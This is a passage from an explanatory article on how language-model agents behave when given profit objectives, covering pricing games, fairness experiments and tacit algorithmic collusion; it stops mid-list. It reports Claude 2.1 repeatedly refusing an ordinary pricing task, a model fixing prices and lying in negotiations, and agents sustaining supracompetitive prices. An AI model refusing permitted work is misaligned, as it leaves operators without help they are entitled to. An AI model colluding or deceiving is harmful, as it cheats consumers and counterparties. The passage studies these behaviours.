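# How language-model agents behave when told to make a profit

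## What it means to give a language model a profit objective

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these models. Since about 2023, researchers, and then businesses, have also used them to set prices, haggle, trade assets and run shops. They give the models a profit objective, which is a written instruction to make as much money as they can. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

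Telling a language model to make a profit specifies what the operator wants but doesn't determine what the model will do. The evidence can be read in three ways: LLM agents pursue profit single-mindedly, they reproduce conventions and fairness norms from the human writing they learned from, or they lose track of what they are doing over a long task. More than one of these can be true of the same agent, and distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how such an agent works.

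### From text predictor to agent

Language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it written by people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author. In one of its examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some understanding of David's ambitions and how people act on them. Post-training then narrows the range of characters the model plays. Developers give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust it until the assistant's replies suit them. Fish and colleagues summarize the objective as human satisfaction with the reply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as one particular character,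 helpful, honest and harmless, whose lines the model has become good at predicting.

As these works describe training, neither phase involves profit. An operator who wants the model to make money asks for this later, in the prompt, after training has shaped the model's character for other purposes.

A model that only answers messages cannot run anything, so an LLM agent adds a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it picks and reports the results back to it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and the programmer Simon Willison adds that the loop runs "to achieve a goal".

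The pricing agent of Fish and colleagues shows the loop in its simplest form. Two firms sell competing products for 300 periods, and a separate agent sets each firm's price. Each period, the program sends the model a prompt that gives its goal, the unit cost and a hint that discourages absurdly high prices. The prompt also includes a record of both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods, the plans and insights the model wrote last time, and instructions for formatting the answer. The model replies with some reasoning, new plans and insights, and a price. The program calculates each firm's sales at the two prices, adds the figures to the record and calls the model again.

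The model remembers nothing between calls. By period 200 the record no longer includes anything before period 100, so a price the model tried in period 40 is lost unless the model wrote it down and kept copying it forward. Early agents could also make more basic mistakes. In a talk also titled *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) showed GPT-4 submitting the letter C instead of a price and, on another occasion, writing a made-up error message into its own file of insights.

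A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context. Longer tasks overflow the context, and the model's recall worsens as the context fills. The remedies Anthropic describes include having the model summarise the conversation and restart from the summary, and having it keep notes in files that it reads later. Summaries can omit a detail that only later turns out to be important. When a shopkeeping agent forgets a delivery for that reason, the failure is partly due to the scaffold.

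### A stated goal, a trained reward and an imitation

Three quite different arrangements go by the name of a profit-seeking model, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

The simplest way to give a language model a profit objective is to state it in the prompt. Fish and colleagues tell their agents to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run" but don't tell them how. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, so even if the agent earns nothing for 300 periods, only the text of the next prompt changes.

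Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. The model acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter seller agent trained on a score that combined the surplus it extracted from buyers with how well it kept to its constraints. The score rose from −0.329 to +0.407. Early in training the agent closed fewer deals because it had begun to turn down low-margin opening offers, but the deal rate recovered once it learned to make effective counter-offers. GPT-5.4, without that training, closed the most deals of the comparison models but scored only +0.309 because it accepted some poor offers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports a similar gap, with a trained 30-billion-parameter agent earning 4.7 times the mean reward of GPT-5.1. Both papers compare a model trained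 for the task with models that were not trained for it. The results are good evidence that training on profit changes how a model bargains, but much weaker evidence about what the other models were optimizing for.

A profit reward doesn't reliably produce a profit maximiser either. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with profit as the reward in a pricing game against copies of itself. Before training, the model charged so much that it earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. Within 50 rounds of training, it reached roughly the competitive price, but it had learned a habit suited to the market where it trained. When the experimenters multiplied every price and cost by ten, the model still added about half a currency unit to its cost, a markup that had been sensible before and was now far too small.

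Giving a model a profit objective also differs from asking it to imitate people. Horton proposed in 2023 that economists use language models to simulate the participants in their experiments, where a good answer is whatever a person would have done. Fish and colleagues distinguish their own work from this and treat the LLM agent as a new kind of economic agent. A model that splits a sum evenly because people often do so simulates a human subject faithfully but may manage its owner's money poorly. However, if post-training teaches a model to play a character, as Marks and colleagues hold, an agent may still draw on what it learned about people even when nobody has asked it to imitate them.

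### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Pricing experiments compare agents' prices with two benchmarks from economics. If two firms sell similar products, a firm that cuts its price wins customers from the other but earns less on each sale. At the Nash price, neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. This is the competitive benchmark, and economists call any price above it supracompetitive. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their joint profit. It is higher because that owner gains nothing by drawing customers from one firm to the other.

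The price index is 0 when firms charge the Nash price, 1 when they charge the monopoly price, and 0.5 when they charge the price midway between the two. A negative index means that the firms charge less than the Nash price. An index well above 1 means that their prices drive away customers whom a monopolist would have kept, as with Qwen3-0.6B, whose index was 13.1 before its training.

The Nash price is defined for a single round, so a clever profit-seeker need not choose it when rounds repeat. Firms that compete every day may each earn more by keeping prices above it, if each expects the other to punish a cut. An index of 0.8 could therefore come from two shrewd agents, or just as well from two agents that picked the same round number.

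### What each reading predicts

A profit maximiser responds only to what affects profit. Its choices should change when demand or costs change, but not when only the wording or the currency does, once amounts are converted. Fish and colleagues ran their markets at three currency scales because they saw no reason to assume that LLMs are neutral to units. Tran and Yu used a change of currency as a test. Every equilibrium of the pricing game keeps the same index when the currency changes, so a change in the index shows that the model is following a fixed rule. Qwen3-8B, which they prompted without further training, had an index of 1.86 in the original currency and 0.98 when all amounts were multiplied by ten. They call this anchoring, which means choosing a number because it is round or appears in the prompt.

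The other half of the prediction, that behaviour should change with the payoffs, also failed for Qwen3-8B. Tran and Yu had agents trade an asset on private information, in a market where the right order size grows with the volume of other people's trading. Qwen3-8B followed a rule that ignored this volume. On a scale with 0 for competitive trading and 1 for a cartel (a group of firms that agree to restrain competition), the same rule scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on stayed within a few hundredths of the competitive level in both markets, so a conclusion about "LLMs" from either model alone would be wrong. Passing the currency test doesn't prove that an agent maximises profit either, since a shopkeeper who always marks up goods by half their cost would also pass.

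Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Five commercial models each played ten-round games against themselves, with instructions to keep their total penalty low, while the experimenters multiplied all penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Multiplying every penalty by the same factor doesn't change which choice gives the lower penalty, but the models' behaviour changed. Depending on the factor, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 37% to 45% of its decisions and Grok 4.20 in 27% to 91%. Telling the agent in the prompt that it was cooperative or selfish did not reliably have the expected effect. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated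 *more* under the selfish label. Han and colleagues caution that the theory predicts no change only for an agent that cares about nothing but the stated penalties. Their prompts also included a police interrogation and a persona, neither of which scales with the penalties. The result is evidence against the models simply minimising the stated penalties, but it doesn't show what they did instead.

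If agents follow human conventions, they should give up money where people would, and in the same direction. For example, an agent might split money evenly when it could keep more, refuse an insulting offer even though refusing loses it money, or give a discount to a customer with a sad story. Its choices should also respond to social details that don't affect the payoffs, such as who the other party is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides independent support for this mechanism. It found that after further training only on third-person stories about human characters, a model's assistant could take on those characters' traits. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

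Human conventions include dishonest dealing, which makes the two readings hard to tell apart. Marks and colleagues also cite a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. This fits single-minded pursuit of profit, but it also fits a model playing a ruthless trader, because the training text is full of people who fix prices and lie. Marks and colleagues ask whether such goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character or to something else in the model. They point out that reinforcement learning can produce it without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They guess that it is easier for training to reuse characters the model already has, but they are unsure how complete this account is. Evidence about profit can separate the two readings only when it involves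 conventions that cost the agent money to follow.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines incoherence more exactly, as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. The researchers asked a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the error that repeats, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the scatter between runs. Incoherence grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same software problem, those with more actions than the median had more scattered failures, though their average score was similar. An incoherent business agent should therefore vary a lot between identical runs, and vary more as the task gets longer.

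Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on exam questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. Their method measures bias against a correct answer, but a shop has no single correct price. Differences between runs are also hard to interpret in a market, because the model samples its words partly at random and the effects of one lucky early sale can compound. It is more telling when an agent contradicts its own records, for instance by reordering stock that its notes list as already on the way. Anchoring fits none of the three readings well, because it can be consistent from run to run, costs the business money and isn't fair.

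### Why a high balance settles little

An agent's final balance measures how well it did business but does not show what it was pursuing. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run a simulated cross-border shop with more than 60 tools for sourcing, pricing, advertising and customer service. Mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best strategy programmed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's mean. A model that ended with a low balance may have been pursuing profit but unable to calculate shipping costs. Models with similar final balances also reached them differently, some by protecting margins and others by selling fast.

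Tran and Yu found that agents earning the same profit can respond differently to a rival's price cut. They trained one set of agents against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and another set against a rival that kept undercutting. When paired with copies of themselves, agents from both sets held prices slightly above the monopoly level and earned the same profit. Tran and Yu then copied the running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by a tenth. An agent trained against the price-copying rival did not react, so undercutting it would have been profitable. In the first run of the other set, the agent matched the cut in full. What agents write is also an unreliable guide to how they will respond, since most of the prompted models that wrote about price wars never waged one.

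The settings researchers have studied differ in how far they allow such tests. Single games, such as dividing a sum of money, have exact payoffs and end after a few moves, so they are good for detecting conventions but nearly useless for studying long-run coherence. Repeated pricing games keep the exact benchmarks and add a rival that remembers earlier rounds. Business simulations such as Business Arena or Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending business, last many simulated days and have no single right answer. Real shops have human customers who bargain, joke and cheat, and researchers cannot rerun the same week. Asset markets have prices that an experimenter can compare with what the asset is worth, though the agents' own trades may move those prices.

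## Fairness and human conventions in single economic decisions

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) uses language models in place of human subjects in economic experiments. It calls such a model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. An economist describes a situation in the prompt, gives the model any money, information or preferences the experiment requires, and observes its choice.

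Horton and colleagues expect these choices to resemble people's because developers train models to respond as a person would, and because the training text contains many examples of people deciding what to buy, bargaining and negotiating job offers. Researchers have since run thousands of such simulations. Some, including those in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), use laboratory markets where participants forecast prices.

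The purpose of *Homo silicus* is to learn about people, but the experiments are also evidence about which human habits the models have absorbed.

### The price of a snow shovel

The best-known of these experiments draws on a telephone survey of residents of Toronto and Vancouver, reported in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986). One question described a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair or very unfair.

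Respondents did accept some price rises. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each head of lettuce and charged customers 30 cents more, 79% found it acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference with a principle of dual entitlement, under which customers have a claim to the usual price and the firm has a claim to its usual profit. A firm may therefore raise prices to protect its profit, but not to take advantage of a shortage. The way a price rise is presented also affects whether people think it is fair. When a car dealer with a two-month waiting list added $200 to the list price, 71% called it unfair, but only 42% did when the dealer instead stopped giving a $200 discount.

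Dual entitlement predicts that a pricing agent that follows human conventions should pass on higher costs but leave its price alone when demand jumps, whereas an agent that maximised immediate profit would respond to both. The two are harder to tell apart over a longer period. As Kahneman and colleagues note, several economists had already explained fair pricing as good business, because customers who feel cheated look for another shop. An agent that kept shovels at $15 after a storm might therefore be protecting next year's sales rather than following a convention.

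Horton and colleagues put the shovel question to GPT-4, but assigned the model one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100). They collected 100 answers for each combination. The socialist and left-wing agents always judged the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair, while conservative and libertarian agents were more permissive. Agents generally judged larger increases more harshly, and even some conservative agents objected to $100. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical.

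GPT-4 can reproduce a range of human opinions about price gouging, depending on the political identity assigned in the prompt. Every agent in the experiment had a political identity, so the results don't show what GPT-4 would answer without one.

GPT-4 may have seen the original study in training. Horton and colleagues tested whether this explained the results by translating the question into ten languages and having GPT-4 write ten variants with a different product, place or event, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. They also asked GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" versions designed to make the same agents answer differently. Left-leaning agents did not rate the price rises as fairer than right-leaning agents did in any version, though some neighbouring political positions became hard to distinguish or swapped order in translation. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4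 was repeating a memorised result about shovels. It is weaker evidence of how the agents would answer in novel situations, because the variants keep the structure of the original question.

Horton and colleagues also gave models a harder test, adapted from a recent experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones. Oprea offered participants a set of boxes, some with money in them. In one condition participants received the contents of a random box, and in the other they received the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk. People made the same errors in both conditions. So did GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 3 when given the task with new amounts and probabilities. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek mostly gave the correct average, but they clearly showed the human pattern when told they were "very bad at math".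 Horton and colleagues searched the literature for a well-established link between mathematical ability and this pattern, which the models might have memorised, and found none. The models seem to have learned something about how people reason, though the more capable ones mostly don't reason that way unless the prompt leads them to.

Even without memorisation, a model's verdict on a shopkeeper is only a statement, and economists have long preferred to study what people do. Horton and colleagues reply that the training text also contains records of purchases and people explaining their real intentions. A model may have learned what people do from such text, but it doesn't follow that a model that calls the price rise unfair would forgo the extra $5 if it ran the store. A closer test of how the model behaves would have to include a choice that requires it to give something up.

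### Dividing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A first player who cared only about money would give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so refusing a small offer means giving up money to punish the first player.

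The public-goods game tests whether people contribute to something everyone shares. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back 50 points from their own contribution, so they lose 50 points whatever the others do. But all four end up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. The paper's prisoner's dilemma creates the same tension between two players, each of whom can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double.

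Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with eight models or settings, arranged in pairs. One member of each pair used reasoning, which means it wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The table compares their results with typical human figures from earlier research, as reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The human figure for the public-goods game is the average share of the money that people contribute, since they can usually contribute part of it.

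| Player | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–30% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
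| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Without reasoning, most were far more generous than people. GPT-4o split its points equally in 99 of 100 dictator games. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment from the previous year in which models also chose the fair option more often than human subjects did in both the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

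A model that splits 100 points equally may be acting fairly, or it may be choosing 50 because it is the obvious round number. Horton and colleagues also had models choose between two fixed allocations in six dictator games from an experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 for each player over an unequal allocation with a larger total. Across the six games, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards whichever allocation had the larger total, while Llama-3-70B leaned towards whichever gave it the most. GPT-4o's preference for equality is therefore not very general. It divides a fixed total of 100 points in half, but when it can increase the total, it often does that instead.

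These games are also relevant to the worry that models repeat results they have memorised. Charness and Rabin's paper is almost certainly in the training data, as Horton and colleagues point out, yet the models' default choices were quite different from those of the original participants.

In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado asked models for the smallest offer they would accept. GPT-4o's average answer was 10 points out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1's was 22, so both would reject some offers that would have given them points. Models also punished on behalf of strangers, with nothing to gain. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o gave up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59.

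The prompts in these games don't include a profit objective, so a model that gives half the money away isn't disobeying one. The games show what models do when the operator leaves the goal open. Li and Shirado's dictator prompt explains who earns what and asks how many points the model gives. The version in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) asks, "How would you like to divide the money?" Giving also takes nothing from the model that it could have spent.

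### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

In Li and Shirado's results, every reasoning model gave and cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed in the two cooperation games, and DeepSeek-V3 already rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The models in a pair may also differ in more than reasoning, since their developers trained most of them separately.

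Li and Shirado tested the same model, GPT-4o, with and without reasoning in a public-goods game. Its contribution rate was 96% when it answered at once and 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half. In one run, the model's steps began with clarifying the objective and ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring its self-interest. Nobody had asked it to look after its own interest, so in this run, at least, the model adopted a goal while reasoning, as well as working out how to reach it.

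Groups of less generous agents earned less, however. Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play the public-goods game for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it kept its own points and shared in theirs. The partners then contributed less and less, and the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned. Keeping the points earns a player the most in any single round, but over ten rounds it can reduce the contributions that the player profits from. o1 mostly didn't take this into account, but it had not been told to maximise long-run profit. An agent with that instruction should at least consider it.

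Reasoning does not consistently make newer models more selfish. Affonso tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, among them several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40% of its decisions without reasoning and 39% with it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 29% and 27%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

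This may be because most of Affonso's games, unlike Li and Shirado's, last ten rounds against a player who can retaliate. A model that reasons carefully may therefore find good selfish reasons to cooperate. Li and Shirado's result may still hold for games played once.

The differences between models were much larger than the effect of reasoning. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with the human averages in between. Models from the same developer could also differ sharply, with GPT-5.3 cooperating 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%. A business that upgraded its agent from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 might find that it treated suppliers quite differently under the same instructions.

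These rates are not quite comparable. Affonso had nine of the larger models play only against fixed strategies, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, with a single trial in each condition. The 16 others, mostly smaller and cheaper, also played against each other and had five trials. Most models answer cooperation with cooperation, so their rates depend partly on their opponents. By Affonso's counts, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's, which probably explains some of the gap between those two models. It doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because that model cooperated only 2% of the time even after the other player had cooperated.

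Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in those where players have to coordinate. In Affonso's tests, all 25 models had similar coordination scores and came close to the theoretical benchmarks in auctions and guessing games. They differed mainly in games where a player can gain at someone else's expense, so a failure to understand games does not explain the spread either.

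### The last round

Affonso's most useful result for separating profit-seeking from convention concerns the final round. The prompt specifies ten rounds. In the first nine, cooperating may raise a player's total payoff because it encourages the other player to cooperate in the next round. In the tenth round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating only lowers the player's own payoff because no rounds remain. People still cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

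Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, the last round. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%. Both cooperated while it might still be useful and then stopped, as a self-interested player with some foresight would. In round ten, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59% of the time, both about as often as in round nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%.

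Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differ much less in the first nine rounds than in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. Their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But Affonso says the experiment cannot rule out that they are just not inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The percentages pool all ten cooperation games and are based on fewer than a hundred games for each of these models. That is enough to show a difference between zero and more than half, but not to rank the Claude models against each other.

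### How far an instruction moves the choice

These are the models' default behaviours, but a business agent is given an instruction. Horton and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in the Charness and Rabin games by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "You only care about your own payoff". With few exceptions, the models did what the sentence implied. When told to care only about their own payoff, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek, which had tended to choose the larger total payoff, chose the option that paid them most. Other sentences made the same models minimise the difference between the players' payoffs or maximise the total.

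One sentence was enough to remove most of these models' generosity, so that generosity looks more like a default than a commitment. Adding such sentences also made the models better stand-ins for people. Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of selfish, fair and efficient agents that best matched the human choices. For all four models, slightly more than half of the best mixture was selfish, and most or all of the rest was efficient. In new two-stage games, the mixtures had about half the squared error of models without an added sentence.

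The result seems to conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who found that calling an agent selfish didn't reliably make it defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the instruction leaves more open in a repeated game. In a dictator game, a selfish model only has to compare two numbers, while in a repeated game it has to judge whether it would earn more by cooperating for a while. Horton and colleagues met the same difficulty in their two-stage games. In one of these, the first player can take a certain 500 or let someone else make a choice that gives the first player either 800 or nothing, so selfishness alone doesn't determine which option is better.

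A profit objective in a real business usually leaves at least as much open, so other habits, including some unrelated to fairness, can influence the decision without openly contradicting the instruction. Horton and colleagues asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, after giving each agent an opinion on which mattered more. All five favoured whichever division the prompt presented as the current one. Labelling an option as current multiplied the odds of GPT-4 choosing it by about 2.5, and of GPT-4o choosing it by about 1.4. A pricing agent with the same bias would tend to keep yesterday's price. If it did so after a snowstorm, its owner could easily mistake the bias for a sense of fairness.

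It is less clear how much a profit instruction would change the newest models' behavior in these games. Affonso registered conditions with a goal stated in the prompt but did not run them at scale. The final-round results therefore don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would still cooperate in round ten if its owner had asked for the highest possible score.

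## Prices set by competing agents that cannot communicate

In the previous section's games, the model mostly chose its own goal. Fish and colleagues instead give each pricing agent a profit objective and a competitor it cannot message. Each agent sees the prices its rival has charged, so it can send signals only through its own prices.

High prices in such a market would be hard for competition authorities to act against. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids sellers to agree not to compete, but it doesn't require them to compete, as Judge Richard Posner observed in a line that Fish and colleagues quote. Two shops that each let a language model set their prices, without discussing it with each other, have not made such an agreement.

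### The market and its arithmetic

The market uses logit demand, a standard way for economists to model customers who choose between similar products. In each period, firm *i* sells

$$q_i = \beta \cdot \frac{\exp\left(\frac{a_i - p_i/\alpha}{\mu}\right)}{\exp\left(\frac{a_0}{\mu}\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{a_j - p_j/\alpha}{\mu}\right)}$$

units and earns a profit of

$$\pi_i = (p_i - \alpha c_i)\, q_i.$$

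The symbols mean the following:

- *p*ᵢ is the firm's price, *c*ᵢ its cost per unit before currency scaling, and *a*ᵢ the quality of its product.
- *a*₀ is the appeal of the outside option, which is to buy from none of the firms.
- *μ* measures differentiation, or how different the products seem to customers. When it is small, a slightly lower price attracts nearly everyone.
- *α* is the currency scale, and *β* the scale of sales.
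- *n* is the number of firms, and the sum runs over all of them.

Each firm's share of the customers is the appeal of its product at its current price divided by the total appeal of all the options.

Fish and colleagues set both qualities to 2, both costs to 1, the outside option to 0, differentiation to 0.25 and the scale of sales to 100. With a currency scale of 1, the formulas give the figures in this table, which are calculations rather than experimental results.

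| Prices | Firm A sells | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price, 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.662, B stays at 1.925 | 62.2 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

In the middle row, (2 − 1.925) / 0.25 = 0.3, so each firm's appeal is exp(0.3) = 1.35, and the outside option's is exp(0) = 1. Each firm therefore sells 100 × 1.35 / (1 + 1.35 + 1.35) = 36.5 units and makes 0.925 on each. In the bottom row, A's appeal rises to 3.87 while B's stays at 1.35. A makes less on each unit but sells enough more that its profit rises, and B earns less than if both had charged the Nash price.

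If B charges the monopoly price, A's most profitable price is 1.662, which earns A an extra 7.4 for one period. If B then starts competing and both firms fall to the Nash price, each earns 11.5 less per period than it did at the monopoly price. One period of retaliation outweighs A's gain if A values next period's profit at least about two-thirds as much as this period's. If B would retaliate forever, the cut is a mistake as long as A values next period's profit at more than about 40% of this period's.

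### Programs that learned high prices by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had already simulated this market, with the same qualities, costs and differentiation, using much simpler programs. These programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry is the estimated present and future profit from charging a certain price, given the two firms' prices in the previous period. With 15 prices to choose from, there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the table has 3,375 entries.

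After every period, the program revises one entry:

$$\text{new} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{old} + \lambda \times (\text{profit now} + \delta \times \text{best estimate for the next period})$$

The learning rate *λ* is the weight the program gives to its latest experience. The discount factor *δ*, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look bad, so it chooses at random at first and then does so less and less often.

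Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. In nearly all of them, the programs eventually settled on a fixed strategy. On average, the firms earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit available from charging the monopoly price instead of the Nash price. Their prices were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Firms can earn most of the extra profit without reaching the monopoly price because profit rises quickly at first as both firms raise their prices above the Nash price. By the formulas above, two firms that charge the price midway between the Nash and monopoly prices earn 71% of the extra profit.

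Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs were colluding, because a program that has failed to learn may also charge too much. They forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it, so keeping prices high was usually more profitable. The researchers also made the programs short-sighted, which should make punishment ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.35, the programs' share of the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of what remained. Programs without memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also priced close to the competitive level.

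At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn this, or about eight years for a shop that changes its price every five minutes. A firm could first train its program in a simulation, where a session takes seconds of computing time, but much of what the program learns is specific to the rival it trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the programs' share of the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%. The programs then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

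Language models avoid most of this delay because their developers have already trained them on vast amounts of text. A shopkeeper can describe the task in ordinary words, and the model starts with some knowledge of customers, competitors and price wars. Fish and colleagues' experiment ran for 300 periods, which would take 25 hours at one price every five minutes. They also cite research showing that rivals can exploit Q-learning programs, and they expect language models to avoid this weakness.

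A language model's prior knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets, so it can learn to charge high prices only from the profits it earns. A language model might learn to charge them in the same way, or it might do so because its training data included claims that undercutting is bad business.

### Choosing a model that could price at all

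Fish and colleagues first checked whether language models could set a sensible price as the only seller in a market, giving each model three runs. GPT-4 settled on the monopoly price in all three, and in 96% of periods after the first 100 it earned at least 99% of the highest possible profit. GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 Chat 13B never settled on that price. The main experiment therefore used GPT-4 (version 0613).

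Claude 2.1 failed in an unusual way, abandoning two of its three runs, in periods 2 and 6, by refusing ten times in a row to set a price. In one refusal, it objected that its recommendations could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. Concern about fairness overrode the profit objective, even though the request was ordinary and the seller had no competitor to collude with.

The researchers also used the single-seller market to test how much GPT-4 depended on its notes. The model settled on the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept both its plans and its insights, in 11 when the program erased the plans between periods, in 12 when the program erased the insights, and in only 6 when the program erased both. In every case it could still see sales and prices from the last 100 periods, so without notes, that data was often not enough for the model to follow through on a price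 search.

One two-seller run shows how fast prices can move without training. The agent had a unit cost of $1 and began at $1.50, while its rival began at $3.75. In period 4 the agent made its best profit, 52.9, by charging $1.75 against the rival's $2.50. It wrote in its notes that it should stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor. The rival then lowered its price, and by period 8 both were charging $1.85. In period 9 both charged $1.80 and made a profit of 32.7 each, a price index of about 0.72. The pair had come close to the monopoly profit after seeing fewer prices than a Q-learning program has to choose from, but nine periods are too few to show where they would settle.

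### Two prompts with the same goal

The main experiment compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both begin with the same description of the task and the same long-run profit objective, and both ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what comes next:

- P1 repeats the goal of maximising profit and adds that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability".
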